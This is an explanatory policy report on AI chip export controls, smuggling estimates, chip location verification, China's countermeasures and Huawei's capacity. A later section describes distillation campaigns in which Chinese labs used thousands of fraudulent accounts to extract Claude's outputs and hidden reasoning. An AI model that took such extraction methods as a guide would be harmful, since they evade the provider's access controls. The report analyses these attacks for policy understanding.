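The most widely quoted estimate comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this into a number of chips by assuming one kilowatt each. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including other equipment, the total would be about 1.1 million. That is more than all the chips BIS approved for sale to China, although the total would be lower if many of the smuggled chips were Blackwell chips, which use more power.

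SemiAnalysis compares the number of chips leaving factories with the number it can find in data centres outside China, and has consistently found fewer in the data centres. Some of its sources are private, so outsiders cannot check the whole calculation. Any data centre outside China that the firm misses also makes smuggling look larger.

The firm supports its estimate with public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Some mismatch is normal because Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. Some of the gap also consists of general-purpose servers, which anyone may sell to China. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia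 average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is far too high for general-purpose servers.

Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. If each server costs $400,000 and holds eight chips, that gives:

$11 billion ÷ $400,000 = 27,500 servers

27,500 × 8 = 220,000 chips

220,000 × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 0.3 gigawatts

On these assumptions, the public statistics for 2026 account for about a fifth of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest must come from earlier years, routes the statistics miss, or the firm's private data. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is re-export from the United States, the route Hsu used.

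Grunewald draws on reported cases. Two people who know Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, said she helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. Nobody has established how many of these were Megaspeed's. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the company's 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said visits to more warehouses had accounted for “substantially” all of them. But two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

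*The Hater's Guide To Megaspeed* (Zitron, 2026) relays a much higher figure from Culper Research, a short seller, which profits when the shares it writes about fall. Culper suggests that smuggling may account for more than $43 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the 2026 fiscal year, or about 1.4 million chips at $30,000 each. By contrast, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had reached China during 2024, with a central figure of 140,000.

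The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and partly because they use different methods. Counting reported cases misses smugglers who were not caught, while subtracting the chips accounted for from the total treats every missing chip as smuggled. Several kinds of evidence reasonably support a total in the hundreds of thousands. A million or more is plausible but depends heavily on data that only SemiAnalysis has seen.

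Even the lower totals are large compared with the legal trade. Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under licence, and that smuggled and rented chips together probably made up almost half of China's AI computing power. Critics of the controls can cite this as proof that the controls do not work. Supporters can answer that the United States has hardly tried to enforce them, and that Chinese companies would not pay smugglers' prices for hardware without a warranty unless the alternatives were worse.

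### Measuring distance by signal delay

Export officials now rely mostly on documents and visits to find out where a chip is. Several researchers have proposed using the chip itself to verify its location. They include Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, who wrote *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank.

The manufacturer gives each chip a secret digital key and keeps a record of the matching public key. A trusted server at a known location then sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. A valid signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far it can be from the server.

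Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the measured time covers the journey in both directions:

Maximum distance in kilometres = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after 12 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,200 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip is not in China, because the nearest likely Chinese site, on the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres away. The strict physical limit is the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which would raise the maximum distance to 1,800 kilometres and still leave Hainan out of range.

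The same 12 milliseconds would prove much less in Bangkok, which is about 800 kilometres from the Chinese province of Yunnan. To rule out China, the reply would have to arrive there within about 8 milliseconds. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from the border, so the limit would be 1.4 milliseconds and the server would have to be very close to the data centre. For the checks to be useful, a government therefore needs trusted servers near where it expects chips to be.

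A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. A chip 300 kilometres away could in theory answer in 3 milliseconds but might take two or three times as long. Officials would therefore have to treat a slow reply as a reason to look further. The chip also has to be connected to the internet, and some operators keep sensitive computers offline for legitimate security reasons. How far officials can trust the result depends on how well the secret key is protected. The method locates the chip, not its user, so it cannot detect a Chinese company renting computing power in Malaysia.

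### What Nvidia now requires

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a product introduced in 2025, already uses some of these ideas. It lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. It uses server data and communication delays to check whether the chips are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It was optional for customers at first.

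On 30 November 2026, three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require neocloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, and created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president for global intelligence. It also supported legislation to give the new remote-access rule a firmer legal basis. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) calls the programme a pivot for Huang.

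The tool is free (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), and a cloud company that wants more chips has a strong reason to install it. But Nvidia says it covers just over 100,000 data-centre chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone bought. The new requirement would not have applied to Hao Global, an American company, and it does not clearly apply to foreign buyers outside the cloud business. Where the tool is in use, a group of chips that suddenly stops reporting would at least give Nvidia a reason to visit, provided someone is watching and the company tells BIS.

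### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. That version, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the commerce secretary up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted, as far as existing techniques make practicable.

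The bill allows inspections, statements by companies, or signals that a chip sends when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), so it does not require checks based on signal delays. The choice matters because a company's statement about its own chips is the kind of evidence that smugglers already falsify. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, which would give a dishonest operator time to prepare.

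The March version also has a gap, because it covers only chips exported lawfully. A smuggler who buys chips from a supplier in Texas, supposedly for use there, might get ones without the mechanism. Manufacturers could close the gap by building the mechanism into every chip they sell, including those for American customers, but the quoted text does not require them to.

The defence bill released on 8 December 2026 contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). If the bill becomes law with the one-year limit intact, the requirements need not take effect until late 2027, and tracking chips sold before then may depend on software updates or inspections.

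### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements “new, untested, and potentially infeasible.” Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives responded “yeah, of course we can do this” in private technical discussions but put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Both statements could be honest. Fleet Intelligence shows that Nvidia can estimate the location of chips whose owners cooperate, but a system for catching smugglers has to work even when the owner is trying to mislead it.

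A more serious worry among security engineers is that any new way to communicate with a chip gives attackers something to exploit. A flaw in a feature shared by millions of chips could expose hospitals and banks as well as AI companies. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 against putting back doors or remote "kill switches" in chips for this reason. His argument is much stronger against a switch that can disable a chip than against a feature that only answers a challenge, which needs no access to the customer's data and no power to interrupt its work. But Foster intends to propose licences to operate advanced chips, which a system would verify before a chip could connect. Reber's objection would apply in full to that proposal.

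Privacy depends on how much the system collects. A delay check needs only the chip's identity and the time of its reply, but a complete record of these checks would show how many chips each company owns and roughly where they are, which competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to know. A system that also monitored the chips' performance would reveal more. Congress could restrict what data Nvidia and BIS may keep, but foreign customers would have to trust American institutions to respect the limits.

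Some customers will not accept chips that verify their location. Chinese officials have voiced suspicions about tracking in American chips, and a government in the Gulf or Southeast Asia may also dislike a device that reports to Washington. The industry fears losing exports to suppliers that don't require verification. But three companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, argued in a letter to congressional leaders that better verification would bring faster export approvals, larger contracts and access to new markets. They develop location technology and acknowledged that they would benefit, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of an NBC report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

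Their argument has become more persuasive since the November rule. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and say Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot fill existing orders. A lawful buyer in Malaysia who could not otherwise get chips might well accept ones whose location can be verified.

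### Who would investigate

The electronic check itself should cost little, since a chip can sign a short message in a fraction of a second. Investigating failed checks would cost more. If a million chips answered one challenge a day and one reply in a thousand failed for innocent reasons, officials would get 1,000 false alarms a day. They could repeat the checks automatically and look for groups of chips that fail together, but they would eventually have to send someone to inspect some sites in person.

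BIS has very few people abroad to do that. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, according to the Center for a New American Security. Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would fill about 17,000 eight-chip servers. An inspector who spent five minutes on each server would need about 35 working weeks to count Megaspeed's chips alone. Electronic checks would let that officer focus on sites where chips had stopped responding, and more officers would make the checks worthwhile. BIS inspectors would still need the host government's permission to enter a data centre.

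## China's response: domestic chips and controls of its own

Since July 2025 Chinese officials have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, told companies not to buy some of them and held up imports of others. The price of smuggled Nvidia chips in China could fall if Beijing let in all the chips that Washington has approved. China has also built export controls that resemble the American ones.

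### Limits on buying Nvidia's chips

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington let H20 sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking, the idea behind the Chip Security Act. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In August Chinese officials advised companies against using the H20, especially for government work. In September they told the largest internet companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. In November Reuters reported that new data centres built with state money had to use domestic AI chips.

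Protecting domestic chipmakers was probably at least as important to Chinese officials as security. A government has good reason to worry about foreign chips that might report their location, but officials who were sure the H20 had a back door would have been unlikely to let ByteDance and Tencent import the closely related H200 a year later.

Beijing has been more selective about the H200. In January 2026, customs officials said the chip could not enter the country, according to Reuters. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that by July officials were telling Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited quantities for training models. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and they wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). The first deliveries, in August,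 came under case-by-case Chinese import licences, James reported, so an H200 now needed permission from both governments.

Beijing had still not approved large imports by early November, when two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. The true figure is probably lower, unless many of the chips arrived through other channels. At $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would have cost $18 billion, more than seven times the licensed Hopper sales to China that Nvidia reported for the quarter ending in October.

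Chinese companies are still interested in Nvidia. AsiaOne also cites a report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that complies with American rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

### Rare earths and other countermeasures

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking machines. China refines roughly nine-tenths of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, the Commerce Ministry began requiring licences to export seven of these metals. On 9 October it added five more. Products made abroad would also have needed a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. The ministry planned to review applications case by case if the goods were for making logic chips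 at 14 nanometres or below (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips), or for AI research with possible military uses.

The October rules worked much like the American foreign direct product rule, and came about ten days after BIS published its Affiliates Rule. The two governments then suspended these measures together, with China's suspension lasting until 10 November 2026. China left its April licences in place. American officials therefore have to consider that China might respond to a new chip control by further restricting magnet exports.

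Beijing continued to retaliate in 2026, mostly against named companies. On 22 June it announced restrictions on 56 American entities, covering Chinese exports to them and government purchases from them. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) describes this as a likely response to the Pentagon adding Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies two weeks earlier. On 5 August China put controls on drone exports to the United States and banned dealings with six American entities, Fortune (2026) reported. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* puts the number of entities at seven. It adds that new regulations let officials restrict Chinese citizens' foreign travel in cases involving technology exports, which means both countries now treat engineers' knowledge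 as something they can control.

The dispute reached AI models in September. On the 8th, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to China's Ministry of Commerce (2026). The next day, the ministry called the accusation groundless and promised unspecified "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, as reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). China also warned of retaliation after BIS issued its chip rule in November, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026).

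### What Huawei and Cambricon can make

According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said in September 2026 that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, though Huawei conceded that data on Nvidia's share were hard to collect. The claim is plausible but modest, because Nvidia's legal sales in China had been close to zero for most of the previous year.

Neither Huawei nor Cambricon publishes full production figures, so the best numbers are reported plans. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, and that December that Cambricon aimed for 500,000 AI chips, most of them weaker than the 910C. Huawei's target converts into H200s as follows:

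600,000 × 12,500 = 7.5 billion TPP

7,500,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 474,000 H200s

That is a little over half the number of Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS approved for sale to China. Huawei's target is also only about 3% of Nvidia's output, measured in TPP. At an assumed $40,000 per Blackwell chip, quarterly revenue of $78 billion would represent nearly two million chips a quarter, or about 280 billion TPP a year. Chris McGuire, who favours strict controls, made similar estimates for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, of 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027.

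Individual chips compare better. The figures for the 950DT and 960 in this table are from the plans Huawei announced in September 2025.

| Chip | On sale | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2025 | about 36,000 | 8.0 |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 12,500 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 (planned) | about 8,000 | 4.0 |
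| Ascend 960 | 2027 (planned) | about 16,000 | 9.6 |

Under those plans, the 960 will match the processing power of Nvidia's 2022 H100 but have much faster memory. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has since split the chip into two versions and brought the training version forward by nine months.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of its 910C chips and can do about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 180 quadrillion for a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that CloudMatrix used almost four times as much electricity as the Blackwell rack. China has plenty of power, so this is a reasonable solution, but needing five times as many chips per system is a serious drawback if chips are scarce. In September Huawei admitted that it could not make enough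 to meet demand, Peddie reports. The shortage also limits its exports. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) names Malaysia and Egypt as markets that Huawei is exploring, but selling chips there leaves fewer for Chinese customers.

One reason for the shortage is manufacturing equipment. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Dutch government has never allowed it to sell one to China. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, instead prints the finest layers in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and causes more defects. Bloomberg put the yield (the share of chips that work) for Cambricon's best chips at about 20%. At that yield, a silicon wafer with room for 60 large chips produces 12 working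 ones, compared with 48 at an 80% yield.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor, may be an even tighter limit. Washington restricted its sale to China in December 2024, but Huawei had already stockpiled foreign HBM. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that CXMT, the leading Chinese maker of working memory, could produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 of Huawei's 910C chips at eight stacks each. But Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source.

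*Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reported that in early December Huawei told prospective buyers of the Ascend 960DT to supply their own HBM. The request suggests that Huawei does not have enough HBM for its customers. Huawei researchers plan to present a possible alternative in February 2027, a custom memory with a 4,096-bit connection, twice as wide as that of HBM4, the current standard. The design would still be far from production at a scale of millions of stacks.

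### The foundry rules

A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The largest is TSMC in Taiwan, which had to stop serving Huawei in 2020. Huawei got around the ban through Sophgo, a Chinese design company, which ordered parts from TSMC as if for its own products. According to the House Select Committee on China (*Moolenaar*, 2026), Huawei obtained millions of Ascend dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside packaged chips, this way in 2023 and 2024. Each Ascend 910C chip contains two dies. Some of Huawei's apparent success in making its own chips therefore depended on dies made by TSMC.

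The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) by reversing the burden of proof, telling foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made at about 16 nanometres or below was a controlled data-centre chip. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, a foundry could overcome the presumption if BIS had approved or authorised the designer, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit rises towards 40 billion in later years for chips without HBM, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion. A dishonest customer can easily understate how fast a chip will run, but a packaging company can check its transistor count.

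BIS accidentally weakened its foundry rule in May 2025, when it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. Foundries could then argue that they no longer needed to make these checks before sending dies to unapproved designers outside China. In August 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee, was still asking BIS to confirm that the foundry rule applied.

The November 2026 rule made the presumption much harder for Chinese designers to overcome. Previously, TSMC could examine certain Chinese designs and decide for itself that they fell outside the controls. It can no longer do this for affected customers, which need a licence unless an exception applies. According to The Straits Times, two people told Reuters that TSMC had halted these customers' orders at 16 nanometres and below, and would generally offer them only 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced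 packaging. Most leading AI chips use processes of 7 nanometres or less, and some Chinese AI designers reportedly used TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect.

According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), BIS also cut back the route through approved packaging companies to stop Chinese companies from ordering through shell companies in third countries. Morrison Foerster notes that a designer's remaining options depend on where it and its ultimate parent are based. Designers from trusted countries have more time to apply for approved status, because the U.S. Department of Commerce moved the deadline to 31 December 2026.

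The rule affects many chips that have nothing to do with AI. The 16- and 14-nanometre processes are about ten years old, and Morales (2026) warned in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* of disruption to chips for phones, televisions and cars. The Chinese business magazine Caixin (2026) reported in *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* that Samsung had told some Chinese customers it would pause deliveries of certain processors while it applied for licences.

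Caixin expects the rule to hurt Chinese model developers but help domestic chipmakers and equipment suppliers. That is probably right over several years. In the short run, designers turned away by TSMC will compete with Huawei and Cambricon for SMIC's limited production lines, so China will probably have fewer AI chips in total.

### Have the controls slowed China?

Judging the controls fairly requires estimating what Chinese companies would have had without them. Chinese AI has advanced quickly since 2022, but it might have advanced faster with unlimited chips. Chinese chip shortages don't prove that the controls work, since Beijing's own import limits cause some of the shortages and American companies are short of chips too.

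A rough estimate can start from Nvidia's sales before the controls tightened. In 2023 the company said that China and the other affected countries had been bringing in 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If Chinese buyers alone now took 20% of sales worth $78 billion a quarter, at $30,000 per chip, they would get:

0.2 × $78 billion ÷ $30,000 = 520,000 chips a quarter

Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October were perhaps 80,000 chips, leaving a gap of about 440,000 a quarter, or nearly 1.8 million a year. Smuggling, renting and domestic production fill some of this gap, but probably not all. The weakest assumption is China's 20% share, which might have fallen anyway because American companies have increased their spending enormously since 2023. Still, three companies that can order $35 billion of inferior graphics cards could afford many better ones.

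Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, working with the research institute Epoch AI, found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI clusters they could identify, and China about 15%. Their data covered only 10% to 20% of the world total, and Chinese owners have reason to hide their clusters. The figures assign chips to countries by location, so China's share leaves out the computing power that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia.

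China's lag in models is smaller than its lag in chips. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Critics of the controls infer that computing power matters less than American officials think. But Chinese developers may have stayed this close by writing more efficient software, using smuggled and rented chips, or distilling American models, and none of these would show that chips are unimportant. A comparison of the best models is also weak evidence of how many experiments a laboratory can run or customers it can serve.

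Chinese developers have often complained of shortages of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its technical report on V3.2, a model released in December 2025, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower world knowledge partly to using less computation in training. Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of the team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. Executives may exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weak product, but DeepSeek had little to gain from admitting a weakness in a technical report. Tencent said in May 2025 that it had enough chips to train several more generations of models, but in November it said that a lack of chips had held down its spending.

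Prices support the complaints. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (over $800,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Washington had loosened its policy on the H200 during that year, so Beijing's refusal to let in large numbers of the chips must explain part of the rise, along with growing demand. Even so, such prices for a chip from 2024 suggest that domestic substitutes are poor or scarce.

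The evidence suggests that the controls have left Chinese companies with considerably less computing power than they would otherwise have. The effect on their best models seems smaller, perhaps a delay of months, and nobody has convincingly separated it from the effects of distillation and Beijing's own policy.

### Did the controls create Huawei's market?

Some evidence supports Jensen Huang's complaint that the controls gave Huawei its customers. Chinese internet companies overwhelmingly chose Nvidia until the controls prevented it, and domestic suppliers then grew fast. Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025, when Washington halted H20 sales, was more than 40 times that of a year earlier.

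China was trying to make its own chips long before the United States restricted AI chip exports. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. Huawei announced the first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before the United States put the company on its Entity List and four years before the first AI chip controls.

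Both accounts can be true, because subsidies pay for factories but don't make ByteDance prefer an Ascend to an H200. Losing access to Nvidia's chips gave private companies a reason to test domestic ones, report their faults and rewrite software for them. Huawei would have struggled to buy that help with state money, so the controls probably gave it a market some years earlier than it would otherwise have had one.

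American export controls no longer fully explain the loss of the Chinese market. When Washington reopened sales of the H20 and then the H200, Beijing restricted the purchases itself. It might not have dared to do so in 2021, when China had less to offer in their place. With Beijing now restricting purchases, an American decision to sell more chips would not by itself win the market back.

The argument about Huawei's market also applies only to finished chips. Nvidia's H200 competes with Huawei's Ascend chips, whereas lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) help Huawei make more Ascends. Someone who wants Nvidia to keep its Chinese customers therefore has good reason to support strict controls on equipment, memory and foundry services. Huawei's trouble finding HBM suggests those controls are hard to get around.

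## The distillation campaigns against American models

A Chinese developer that is short of chips can do some of its computing on an American company's chips, without importing any hardware, by distilling a model such as Claude. The leading American companies forbid customers to build competing models this way, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Since February 2026, Anthropic and the US government have accused a growing number of Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to distill American models.

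### How a student learns from a teacher

Distillation uses one model, the teacher, to train another, the student. A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next and then picking one. In the original method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns to copy all of these probabilities. Training adjusts the student to reduce a number called the loss:

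Loss = −Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log qₜ(v)

Here pₜ(v) is the probability the teacher assigns to token v at position t, and qₜ(v) is the student's. The formula sums over every position and every token in the vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

Quanta Magazine explains the advantage with pictures of animals. Suppose a teacher assigns a photograph a 70% probability of being a dog, 20% a cat, 9% a cow and 1% a car. The student learns from that one photograph that dogs look much more like cats than like cars.

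A developer can also train on the teacher's text alone:

Loss = −Σₜ log qₜ(yₜ)

In this formula, yₜ is the token the teacher produced at position t. If that token was "dog" and the student had given it a probability of 50%, the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69, whatever probability the teacher gave to "cat". Over many answers, though, the text also reveals the teacher's probabilities. A teacher that picks tokens according to its own probabilities will produce "dog" about 70% of the time and "cat" about 20%, so the second loss averages out to the first. A customer who sees only text can therefore make up for much of the missing information by collecting more text.

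An outside customer normally has to use the second method. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the companies' interfaces do not provide the information the first method requires. A company can use the first method on its own models, for instance to make a smaller, cheaper version.

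The most valuable text for distillation is often the model's reasoning. Many recent models work through a problem step by step before they answer, and a student model trained on these steps, called the chain of thought, improves more than one trained on the answers alone. Many American developers therefore hide the steps from customers, and several of the campaigns tried to extract them.

A teacher can also act as a grader. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. A simple program can grade a sum, but *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that it takes a very capable grader to judge whether someone has translated a large program into another language without losing any features. Any customer can ask Claude to grade the student's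 attempts. This saves less computing than training on Claude's text, because the student still has to write every attempt itself, which Lambert says takes most of the computing in reinforcement learning.

### The campaigns Anthropic reported

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

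| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by AI agents, tool use |

DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. It also had Claude write inoffensive alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, which Anthropic thinks would help DeepSeek train a model to steer away from such subjects.

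Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, payment and timing patterns, and data attached to the requests. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign also fitted the company's published product plans. Anthropic caught that campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many ordinary customers also switch quickly, so the switch alone would prove little, but together with the other evidence it makes the accusation fairly convincing. Outsiders cannot check the evidence because Anthropic has not published the underlying records.

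The average account in these campaigns had fewer than 700 exchanges with Claude, a number a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic says the campaigns stood out because hundreds of coordinated accounts together sent tens of thousands of variations on the same narrow request.

In a letter to US lawmakers dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of a later, larger campaign involving more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June. The day after it began, the White House issued a memo accusing foreign organisations, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

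By September, Anthropic had named seven Chinese laboratories, including Xiaomi's, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). One Alibaba operation had reached 151 million exchanges, a figure that may include the 28.8 million. ClawBeat adds that some operations passed their own customers' requests to Claude, so people who thought they were using a Chinese model may have been reading Claude's answers.

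### What 28.8 million exchanges are worth

Anthropic did not report how long the answers in the Alibaba campaign were. If Claude wrote 2,000 tokens in each exchange, at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the campaign produced:

28.8 million × 2,000 = 57.6 billion tokens

57,600 million-token units × $25 = $1.44 million

Long coding sessions produce more tokens. For the February campaigns, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, this campaign would have produced 288 to 720 billion tokens and cost $7 million to $18 million, not counting input. Alibaba could afford any of these sums. It needed false accounts because Anthropic would not sell to it, not to save money.

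Even the lower figure, 57.6 billion tokens, is a lot of text for the later stages of training, when developers refine a model on high-quality examples. It is nine times the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used for this kind of fine-tuning of its reasoning model, R1, according to an estimate cited by CNAS. But it is only about 0.4% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained the underlying model, V3. A developer could take much of its fine-tuning data from Claude and still have to build most of the model on its own.

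The number of exchanges differed greatly between companies, and DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of them. CNAS argues that the February total would far exceed R1's fine-tuning data even if divided among the three companies. That is true of an equal split, but DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to at most 3.75 billion tokens on Lambert's assumptions. Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and thought a small team had probably collected them without much of the company knowing.

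### How much ability passes to the student

DeepSeek has published some of the best evidence on this. In January 2025 it used R1's answers to train several much smaller models based on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares these models' scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

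| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion parameters, although it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The largest student had about a twentieth of the total and still kept most of the teacher's skill at these tests. The smallest did little better on GPQA than the 25% expected from guessing. For a small model, training on a strong model's answers worked much better than reinforcement learning alone. When DeepSeek used reinforcement learning instead of R1's answers to improve the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, the model reached only 47% on AIME.

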